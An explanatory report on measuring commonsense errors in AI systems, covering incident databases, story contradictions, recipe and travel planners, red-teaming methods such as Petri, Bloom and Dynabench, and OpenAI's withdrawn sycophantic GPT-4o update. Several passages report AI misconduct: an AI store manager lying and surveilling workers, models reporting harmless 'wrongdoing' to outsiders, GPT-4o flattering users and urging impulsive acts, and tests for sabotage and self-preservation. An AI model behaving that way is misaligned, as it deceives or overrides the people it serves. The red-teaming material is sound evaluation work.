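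Operators can also benefit from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, says Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it, and admits that covering the story helps with that. This makes amusing mistakes more likely to be reported, though it doesn't make the reports false.

Incident databases collect such reports without removing these biases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one in which AI writes the summaries. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) states that no direct harm has yet occurred, but justifies its classification by stating that the system has directly led to violations of labour rights. Another entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), combines lying, surveillance and an attempt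 to hire someone in Afghanistan in one incident. The number of entries is therefore not a reliable count of failures.

Operators are in a better position because they can record every use. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and describes monitoring the agents' performance and misbehavior. The 26 approvals out of 26 leave requests are also a complete count. They are consistent with any true approval rate above about 89%, but they don't show how many requests a sensible manager would have refused.

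An operator can also rerun a situation to find out whether a strange decision was a one-off. Luna favoured a job applicant who had a muddled CV and had missed an interview. Huxiu reports that in 21 simulated tests, two thirds of the models took the muddled CV as a sign of extensive experience. The sample is small, but it shows that the misreading was not unique to Luna.

Google reported finding content policy violations in real searches on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the rate wouldn't include advice that is useless but harmless. It also counts each unique query once, no matter how many people ask it.

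To measure how often everyday errors occur, an operator would have to draw conversations at random and have people check them. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a commonsense error, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none, and the operator needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checkers can also miss errors. If a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash, "Walk, it's only 50 metres" looks sensible to anyone who reads it quickly and forgets that the user needs the car there. The log ends before the user reaches the car wash, so it doesn't show that the advice failed.

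## Errors in generated stories, recipes and instructions

A question about a car wash at least mentions the car wash, so the model has only one missing fact to supply. In a story or a recipe, the model creates most of the facts itself as it writes, and no question draws attention to the ones that will matter later. Every sentence can be plausible while the whole is impossible, as in this invented example:

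1. Nora dropped her only torch into the river, and it sank.
2. At the hut she lit the stove with her last match.
3. She poured the batter into a hot pan.
4. While the pancakes cooked, she switched on her torch and found a candle.
5. She struck a match and lit the candle.

In sentence 4, Nora uses a torch that is at the bottom of the river, and in sentence 5 she uses a match that she no longer has. The story also omits how the batter in sentence 3 was made. Someone reading a story will assume that Nora mixed it, but a cook following a recipe with the same gap would have no batter to pour.

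Contradictions are hard to find because any two sentences may conflict. A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for Nora's five-sentence story and 124,750 for a story of 500 sentences. Real contradictions look much like the one in Nora's invented story. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes an interactive version of an Indiana Jones film in which a raft is fully inflated after the river rapids. In a later scene it is "the deflated, muddy raft", though nothing has happened to deflate it.

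### From single sentences to plot holes

Even a single generated sentence can defy common sense. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave models three to five everyday words and asked for a plausible sentence containing all of them. Given "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", a person might write that a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it. Models of the time wrote that the dog threw the frisbee, or that someone gave a massage to a table. The best model scored 28.86 on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in reference sentences that people wrote. People scored only 52.43, probably because a sensible sentence loses marks if it describes a different scene from the reference sentences.

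*Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) later used the set's test questions more narrowly, to check whether models can fit given words into a sentence. A sentence about a dog throwing a frisbee for a man to catch would pass.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, studied whole stories. They define a continuity error as a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story, together with what readers know about the world. To test whether models can detect such errors, they planted them in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories:

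1. A model splits a story into three acts and lists the facts stated in the first.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. A program keeps the moderately important ones, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one ruins the story.
3. A model rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
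5. A model that knows which lines changed judges five times whether they cause a contradiction, and has to find one at least four times.
6. At least three people check each remaining story, and a majority has to agree that the error is real.

About 70% of the stories passed the last step, which left 207. The researchers added 207 unedited stories, so a model that guesses would be right half the time. They built a second set from longer fairy tales.

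| Model | Accuracy, average 731 words | Accuracy, average 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |
| People | 76% | not tested |

The human figure comes from nine English students, who answered 50 of the shorter questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them, but on the longer stories no model did much better than guessing. Giving o1 more reasoning didn't help. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

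The researchers then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check on each finding, to check text written by models. It flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In one story, a dragon sleeps for a year until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. The summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep. Models also retold stories in modern settings. The detector flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 53% of GPT-4o mini's.

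These percentages include the detector's own mistakes. If it catches a share h of flawed stories and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, and a share p of all stories is flawed, then

share flagged = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If none of the originals used for the retellings has a plot hole, the detector's false-alarm rate is 14%, and its 74% accuracy on the shorter stories implies that it catches about 62% of plot holes. The true share of retellings with plot holes would then be about 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where misses and false alarms cancel out, and 81% for GPT-4o mini. These estimates assume that models' own plot holes are as easy to detect as planted ones. The comparison for summaries is weaker because the originals are longer and the detector is less reliable on longer texts.

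### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. They sorted contradictions into 19 types under five headings: timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. In one story, for example, a hospital file names a patient as Michael Johnson and his identity card names him as Robert Wilson. OpenAI's o4-mini looked for the errors, and the researchers reported their density:

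density = errors / (words / 10,000)

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning mode | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 |

Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common. Contradictions often appeared long after the original fact. When a date or time was contradicted, it first appeared on average 23% of the way through the story, and the contradiction came at 49%.

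In two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. Li and colleagues suggest treating high entropy as a warning sign. But names and dates usually have many possible alternatives even when they are correct, so it would be fairer to compare the errors with correct names and dates.

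The low densities in the table depend heavily on the checker. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the same prompts and a stronger checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counted in the same way, stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, 48 times GPT-5's figure. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. More likely, o4-mini missed most of the errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported many that weren't there, or both.

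Story length causes another problem in counting contradictions. When a judge read complete stories, it listed 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words but only 9.3 at 100,000 words, so the reported density fell by about half. Wan and Chen therefore counted only errors that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, though the fact they contradicted could be anywhere earlier in the story.

They used this correction to compare two ways of writing a story chapter by chapter. In one, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter and uses it to write the next one. In the other, it keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and can look up earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every report.

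| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The summaries lost exact facts. In a horror story where birth dates decide who is in danger, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The record prevents this kind of error but can make others permanent. In another story, GPT-5.6 Luna changed Bishop Armitage's name to Haldane in chapter 4, entered the new name in the record, and used it from then on.

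The best model looks better in tests on interactive stories. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories of up to 20 steps in which a player's choices shaped what happened next. A step counted as inconsistent only if it established a fact that conflicted with an earlier one and nothing in between explained the change. The score is the share of stories still free of contradictions, averaged over the 20 steps, so a story that first fails at step 11 contributes 50 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less consistent, but its stories had the most meaningful developments, and more developments create more facts that later steps can contradict. A test that stopped at step 10 would have missed 56% of the contradictions that the leading models produced.

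### Whether people and model judges find the errors

People are not a dependable standard for finding errors in long texts. Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. Their checker found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the study gives both figures). They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so the result is better evidence of what people catch when reading quickly than of what a careful editor would find.

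Readers also disagree about what counts as an error in a story. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), agreement among three annotators was 0.36 on whether stories were logical and 0.67 on whether they were rational, where 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements came from different but valid readings of the same text.

Language models used as judges are good at finding blatant contradictions. Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of openly conflicting statements into stories, up to about 100,000 words apart, and the judge reported every one. But it also reported a contradiction of the type being tested for in 6 of 24 control pairs that were consistent. It reported each planted error under about four types on average, so counting individual reports overstates the number of errors. The test didn't measure how well the judge finds subtle errors.

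A strict definition of a contradiction probably helps model judges. Chen and colleagues required their judges to identify the earlier fact, the conflicting claim and the missing explanation. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7% of the time. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) also reports that people generally agreed with model judges' notes on stories of 20 and 100 pages. But people assessed only the problems that the judges had raised, so the study doesn't measure how many the judges missed.

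### When a contradiction is not a mistake

Fiction often contains false statements that are not errors. Ahuja and colleagues found that models mistook a character's bluff for a continuity error and treated magic in fairy tales as a flaw. In one of their experiments, Wan and Chen told a judge not to count lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or the established rules of a supernatural world as errors.

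Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish errors from deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending. In one of their published examples of an error, a very shy pupil suddenly boasts to the whole class. But the story mentions that her classmates were surprised, so the change looks intentional.

Whether a story detail is an error can depend on the setting. A talking horse is normal in a fairy tale, but Ahuja and colleagues count it as an error when a modern retelling keeps the horse and no character reacts to it. Some novelists do this on purpose. Even real mistakes may do no harm. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Dr Watson's war wound is in different places. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that readers can still work out what is true in such a story by considering consistent versions close to the original.

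### Recipes and household instructions

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched Savey Meal-bot, which generated recipes from the leftovers a user typed in. According to the NZ Herald, the political commentator Liam Hehir entered only water, bleach and ammonia, and received a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* describes the result as deadly chlorine gas, but Newshub (2023) more accurately calls the toxic gas chloramine. Other users got recipes for sandwiches with ant poison and potatoes with mosquito repellent.

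Hehir was testing the tool's limits, and people looking for a meal are unlikely to enter those ingredients. The recipe was still a failure of common sense, since any cook would have objected to inedible ingredients. A list of permitted foods would have prevented it without any reasoning by the model. According to Gizmodo, the site warned users that no human had reviewed the recipes and did not promise that a meal was "suitable for consumption".

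PAK'nSAVE retired its Savey Meal-bot in March 2025 after it had generated about 88,300 unique recipes, according to the tool's own page (PAK'nSAVE, 2023). The company has not published how many were unsafe or didn't work, so the failure rate is unknown, as it is for Google's AI Overviews.

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) extracted 351,162 sets of ordinary instructions from web pages and chose 7,000 for a test, 500 in each of 14 topics, including food. The model being tested writes instructions from a goal, a list of resources and a required number of steps. A model judge compares its answer with the original, disregarding harmless differences, and looks for a critical failure, meaning a fault serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable.

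One failed answer explained how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker but gave no cooking time. Another, about selling a share in a jointly owned flat, didn't mention that the co-owners have 30 days to respond. A third told the reader to cut a board into five equal pieces and stack them with the largest on top.

Annotators needed training to agree on which faults were critical. In early trials, some flagged every difference from the original, while others missed clear failures in fluent text. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.59 with better instructions and a qualifying test. GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of three annotators on 83% of 200 answers, and a small judge model trained on GPT-5's verdicts matched on 80.5%.

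The small judge rated 38.5% of Qwen3 8B's answers as having no critical failure, and further training on such instructions raised this to 48.6%. Instructions with more steps were harder for every model. These are small models, and the test restricted each step to one short sentence, which encourages them to leave out times and temperatures. When Chang and colleagues trained models without a length limit, the answers grew by a third or more and scored much higher. The researchers treat this as gaming the judge, although a longer recipe may also be more complete.

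Comparing a generated recipe with a known one is not enough to identify errors, because a good new dish will also differ from the original. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore sorts generated recipes into creative, memorised and nonsensical ones.

### Travel plans

Travel plans are easier to check, because a program can compare an itinerary with timetables, opening hours and prices. *WorldTravel* (2026) has 150 planning tasks with more than 15 linked time constraints on average. The best of ten leading models produced a workable itinerary for 32.67% of them when the information came as text, and for 19.33% when it had to read screenshots of web pages. On the most tightly linked tasks, the rate reached only 36.67% even when the researchers supplied every relevant detail, so missing information was not the main cause of failure. Performance fell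 sharply beyond about ten constraints.

That benchmark appeared in February, before the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models. Developers can also help the model with the checking. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) reports that specially trained planners, and systems that pass the constraints to a conventional solver, largely closed the gap on earlier travel tests.

*TREK* (2026) adds trips that are impossible. Of its 800 tasks, 267 provably have no solution because of the route, the budget or another of the traveller's requirements. A program grades the answers, and a planner that always produces an itinerary fails those 267, even if each day looks sensible.

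## Searching for failures with human and automated red teams

A fixed test such as TREK gives every model the same tasks, regardless of its earlier answers. In red teaming, a person or a program chooses each new input based on the last answer. A tester who finds that a model recommends walking to a car wash might try a tyre shop next, then a shorter distance, and keep whichever change makes the error more frequent. Red teaming aims to find the worst case rather than measure average performance. Most red teams look for ways around the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests, but the same method can find everyday reasoning errors.

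### A human exercise, step by step

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how OpenAI has outsiders test its models before release. The process has roughly seven steps:

1. **Scope.** Staff who have seen early results choose the areas to test. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, for whom and because of whom.
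2. **Recruiting.** The company looks for people who know those areas, and varies their profession, education, age, location and languages.
3. **Access.** Testers get a particular version of the model. It may be an early snapshot without safeguards, a version with some or all of them, or the product already on sale.
4. **Instructions.** Testers learn what the model can do and which risks have priority. For exploratory work, the instructions are often open-ended.
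5. **Logging.** Testers record each prompt with the model's answer, a category, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.
6. **Grading.** Staff compare the finds with the company's policies. If no policy covers a find, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.
7. **Repeatable tests.** Staff turn the best finds into automated tests that they can run on later models.

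OpenAI carried out the last step for its image generator DALL-E 3 by having GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the prompts that broke the rules.

Developers would need to make different choices at several steps to search for commonsense errors. Specialists in biology or law have no advantage in spotting that a car must be at the car wash, so a developer could recruit people who run errands, cook or manage a shop. It would also be better to test the finished assistant with its full instructions than an early snapshot. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an early snapshot's answers may not be representative, and Jo found that a long prompt could undo a correct answer.

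Commonsense failures are also harder to grade. A content policy is unlikely to prohibit advice to walk to a car wash, so such a failure could fall outside the categories that staff act on. However, Ahmad and colleagues report that testers sometimes raise problems with quality of service and user experience. When testers found that GPT-4o's voice mode could unintentionally imitate the user's voice, OpenAI treated this as a product fault as well as a fraud risk.

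Human red teaming is slow and expensive, and its results go out of date when the developer updates the model.

### What testers look for

Ahmad and colleagues list example areas that include the natural sciences, cybersecurity, privacy, medicine, law, elections, bias, and chemical and nuclear threats. Testers in medicine and law look for over-confidence and invented citations. Some testers might find an everyday reasoning error by chance, but none of these areas would lead them to search for one.

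The choice of areas matters because testers mostly find what they set out to find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. A report that testers found no commonsense errors therefore means little unless it includes their instructions, which some published reports that mention red teaming omit.

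For models from late 2025 and 2026, the clearest public record is of automated tests. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tendencies such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. These are faults of motive or conduct, so a model could avoid all of them and still fail at commonsense reasoning, for example by advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

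### A game for finding commonsense errors

For *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) paid people to search for failures of common sense by playing a game against a language model. Each player received two phrases, such as "playing card" and "is capable of", and wrote a yes/no question or a true-or-false statement. One player wrote that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. The model answered immediately, and the player marked the answer right or wrong.

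A player earned five points for a question that fooled the model, plus four for each of the two phrases the player had used. If the model answered correctly, the player still got three points. Other players then answered the question without seeing the original player's answer. The original player lost three points if these checks led the researchers to discard the question, and two if the checks produced a different answer. The game gave people a reason to write hard questions, whereas adversarial filtering, the method behind HellaSwag, can only remove easy ones after someone has written them.

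The opponent was RoBERTa-Large, which the researchers retrained five times on the questions collected so far so that players could not keep exploiting one weakness. As RoBERTa-Large improved, players wrote harder questions, and the best models' accuracy on new questions fell from 74% to 66%. Those models were much larger than RoBERTa-Large, so the players had found weaknesses that different models shared.

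Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept 14,343. Guessing would score about 50%. The best model, Unicorn-11B, scored 70.2% and GPT-3 scored 52.9%, compared with 90.3% for individual people and 94.1% for a majority vote. Unicorn had an advantage over GPT-3 because the researchers trained it on questions from the same game. All these models predate ChatGPT, so the scores are only of historical interest.

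The game also collected many questions that are not about common sense. In a sample of 110, about a quarter required knowing an obscure fact, such as that male seahorses give birth. Supplying Google search results raised Unicorn's accuracy on these questions from 61% to 83%, but raised its overall score by only about three points. Players can fool a model with trivia, so a scoring rule has to discourage that. The researchers removed 421 questions that closely matched text in the search results.

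A follow-up test showed that the correct answers were unreliable. The researchers wrote several close variants of each of 60 questions, for example changing "A bird has 3 wings" to "A bird has only one wing". Unicorn got 68.8% of the individual questions right but answered every version correctly for only 18.3% of the original questions.

### Dynabench's repeated rounds

Dynabench, a website built by Facebook's AI researchers and several universities, made such contests a continuing process. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, explain that people try to write examples that a model will get wrong but another person will get right. The organisers train a stronger model on the results and start a new round against it. They reported these totals for the first four tasks:

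| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement follows from a passage | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The last column shows the share of all examples that fooled the model and were confirmed by other people as errors. The first task comes closest to testing common sense, because deciding what follows from a passage often takes everyday knowledge. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of this skill scored no higher than 50% on the task's second and third rounds, where guessing among three labels gives about 33%.

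The hate speech task gives the best evidence that repeated rounds improve a model. Error rates fell over four rounds, and the gain extended beyond the players' own examples, since the final model scored 94% on diagnostic questions they had not written.

These results also describe models from 2021 or earlier. The approach is still in use, and a recent example is Google DeepMind's contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong. But it costs more than ordinary data collection. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of a checked adversarial example at about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two older collections, and expect it to rise as models become harder to fool.

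### How automated search works

A program can do the same job with language models in place of the human players. One model proposes questions, the model under test answers them, and a third model or an answer key grades the answers. The program then feeds the results back to the first model, which proposes more questions like those that caused failures.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, search for whole topics instead of single questions:

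1. GPT-4 proposes five topics within a field such as history, after reading a list of earlier topics and the test model's accuracy on each.
2. The program drops topics that too few people care about. For factual fields, it requires a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.
3. GPT-4 writes about 50 questions on each remaining topic. It has the relevant articles in front of it, or a program to compute the answers, and the test model does not.
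4. The test model answers, and the program adds the topics and accuracies to the list.
5. After eight rounds, the program tests a whole group of models on the proposed topics and picks the topic with the highest value of J:

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is one minus the correlation between the models' actual ranking on the topic and the ranking that older tests predict. The researchers set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 to bring the three terms to a similar scale.

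Suppose three models score 60%, 55% and 50% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.40 and separation is 0.033, which together add 0.73 to J. If all three models scored 50%, difficulty would be 0.50 and separation zero, adding 0.50. The formula therefore scores topics that distinguish between models higher than topics on which they are all equally weak. That suits someone building a leaderboard, but a developer looking for one model's faults would do better to leave separation out.

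One run cost about $15. The resulting tests were 22% harder than human-written ones by the researchers' measure and revealed surprising gaps. For instance, Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on standard economics questions but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after the carmaker.

AutoBencher covers mathematics, history, economics, science, languages and safety, so it has not shown that the method works for common sense. Step 3 would be the main obstacle. An encyclopedia can confirm a date, but few articles mention that a car has to be present to be washed. Without a source to check against, the model that writes the questions has to answer them using its own common sense, which may have the same gaps as the tested model's.

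### Automated searches for everyday errors

Wu and colleagues' rewriting loop for SaliTrap automatically searched for failures by disguising impossible tasks more deeply whenever a model recognised them as impossible. A separate editing step corrected the loop's side effects by removing conspicuous regulation numbers, science-fiction vocabulary and disclaimers that earlier rewrites had added, and by cutting overlong questions to a few everyday sentences.

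Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, started some of their searches from HellaSwag questions. Their program chooses between exploring new topics and making small changes to a question that has already caused failures. For each question v derived from an earlier question u, it computes

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β × √(log N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of times the program has tried to build on a question, and E is the number of those attempts that made the model fail. The first term raises the score of questions that have led to failures, and the second raises the score of questions that the program has hardly explored. Suppose β is 1 and N(u) is 20. A question with 8 failures in 16 attempts scores 0.93, and one with a single failure in 4 attempts scores 1.12. The program therefore tries the second question next, despite its lower failure rate.

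In the searches that began with HellaSwag, Grok-4.1-fast failed 35% of the generated questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59% and GPT-4o mini 71%. A search can therefore still find many errors after a fixed test has become too easy, but these failure rates are weak evidence about common sense. Many of the failures may concern facts rather than common sense, because 62% to 76% of the search steps for these four models looked for new topics, and the program could use web searches to write and check questions.

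A search can also drift towards questions that nobody would ask. *PQR* (2026) addresses this with a program that learns from each round which strategies make a question-answering system fail and which rules keep the questions realistic.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri as an open tool in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction on what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a user and a setting, talks to the model under test over many turns, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions covering deception, flattery, power-seeking and similar behaviour.

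Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. This comes close to a commonsense error, since most adults would see nothing to report. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story pattern, which would make this a stereotyped default. A model may also have recognised the sugar as harmless but taken the scenario as a cue to act, and the published summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

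*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which followed in December 2025, measures one behaviour that the researcher has already identified. A model analyses a description of the behaviour, then writes many scenarios that might elicit it. Another model runs these scenarios with the model under test, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The best judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 on 40 transcripts.

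The four benchmarks released with Bloom test for flattery of deluded users, sabotage, self-preservation and a model's favouritism towards itself. None tests common sense, but both Bloom and Petri could be used to do so. The non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains Petri, and its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, describes more than 170 built-in instructions and 38 scoring scales. Users can also write their own. A developer could tell the auditor to plan errands with the model and the judge to look for plans that cannot work. An add-on to the latest version of Petri also runs tests with an assistant's real instructions and software.

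### Why a search's failure rate is not a rate of use

Suppose a search tries 100 prompts about errands where an object has to come along, and the model fails 60 of them. If one ordinary conversation in 6,000 involves such an errand, and the model fails on 60% of those and makes no other commonsense errors, its overall failure rate is

0.60 × 1/6,000 = 1/10,000

If one conversation in six involved such an errand, the same search result would imply one failure in ten conversations. In general,

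overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where w is the share of ordinary conversations of each kind and f is the model's failure rate on that kind. A search can provide evidence about f for the kinds it tries, but it provides none about w. It also tends to overstate f, because the searcher keeps the wordings that work best. Even so, a rate of one in 10,000 is not necessarily negligible. A service with 10 million conversations a day would fail 1,000 times daily.

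The failure rate also depends on who is searching. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to different auditor models. For one planted quirk, the altered and normal models' scores differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the auditor, and by about six with other auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also change with the background material an auditor receives. A search may therefore find nothing because the auditor was poor at finding failures, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true frequency of a behaviour is generally unknown.

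### Fixes that work only for known failures

Once a developer knows that a model fails the car wash question, it can train the model on that question and similar ones. The model may then pass the test without getting better at checking prerequisites. Something like this may have happened with the Alice puzzle, where a later model solved the published version but did badly on a new version.

Repeated rounds expose this problem, since players will move on to questions about tyre shops once those about the car wash no longer fool the model. Kiela and colleagues warn that players may concentrate so much on the newest weakness that a model loses abilities it gained in earlier rounds, a loss that new rounds can fail to reveal. They recommend testing every model on all the old rounds as well as on good fixed tests. They also cite evidence that training only on adversarial questions made models worse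 at ordinary ones, while training on a mixture did not.

Another safeguard is to keep whole topics out of training. Talmor and colleagues divided their questions so that no topic phrase in the training set appeared in the test set. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) goes further by using Petri to check repairs and instructing it to invent a new scenario instead of reusing a known template. For the car wash error, an auditor might invent a customer taking a suit to be altered. It should also try paired errands that don't require bringing anything.

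### Questions that fool people too

Anyone who earns points for fooling a model has a reason to write confusing questions. In an earlier question-answering contest that Kiela and colleagues describe, people also scored lower on questions players had written against stronger models. Talmor and colleagues began telling players about rejected questions and deducting points for them. Checkers then agreed with the question writers more often, but the questions became easier, and Unicorn's accuracy rose from 66% to almost 70%.

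Faulty answer keys matter more in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search collects apparent failures. Checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's answers. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, and a strong model correctly answers 98% of the questions with correct keys. The model will truly fail about 19 of those 950 questions, but it will appear to fail nearly all of the other 50. More than 70% of its recorded failures would come from wrong keys. Huang and colleagues therefore restrict their search to questions with answers that a program can verify, which excludes much everyday advice.

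For everyday advice, developers need people who haven't seen the answer key to answer each question the red teams find, and they have to decide how much agreement to require. Requiring nine people in ten to get a question right would remove most ambiguous questions. It would also remove the car wash question, since only 71.5% of the people in Opper's poll gave the right answer, which was to drive. More careful checkers would probably agree more often, so the instructions they receive affect which failures developers keep.

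## Tests of an unreleased model

Before releasing a trained model, developers can red-team it, run benchmarks, have staff try it and give it to a small share of users. If the results conflict, someone has to decide which to believe. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such decision, about an update to GPT-4o that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

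OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of its models at the time:

1. Staff ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced employees spent a lot of time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks", and their purpose is to catch problems that automated tests miss.
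3. Safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block the release. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. The most capable models went through red teaming as well.
4. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. Staff looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

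The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fixed tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

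OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect many users.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if it had no exact measurement of them. It also promised to give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. "Reliability" could cover commonsense errors, but OpenAI doesn't define the word.

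### What carries over to commonsense errors

Users' ratings are a poor way to detect either flattery or bad advice, since someone may press thumbs-up before finding out that the advice doesn't work.

An A/B test is also too insensitive to detect a rare error. Suppose that 1% of conversations get a thumbs-down for other reasons, that the new version makes a commonsense error in one conversation in 10,000, and that one affected user in ten notices and gives a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down rate then rises from 1% to 1.001%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need more than 1.5 billion conversations in each group.

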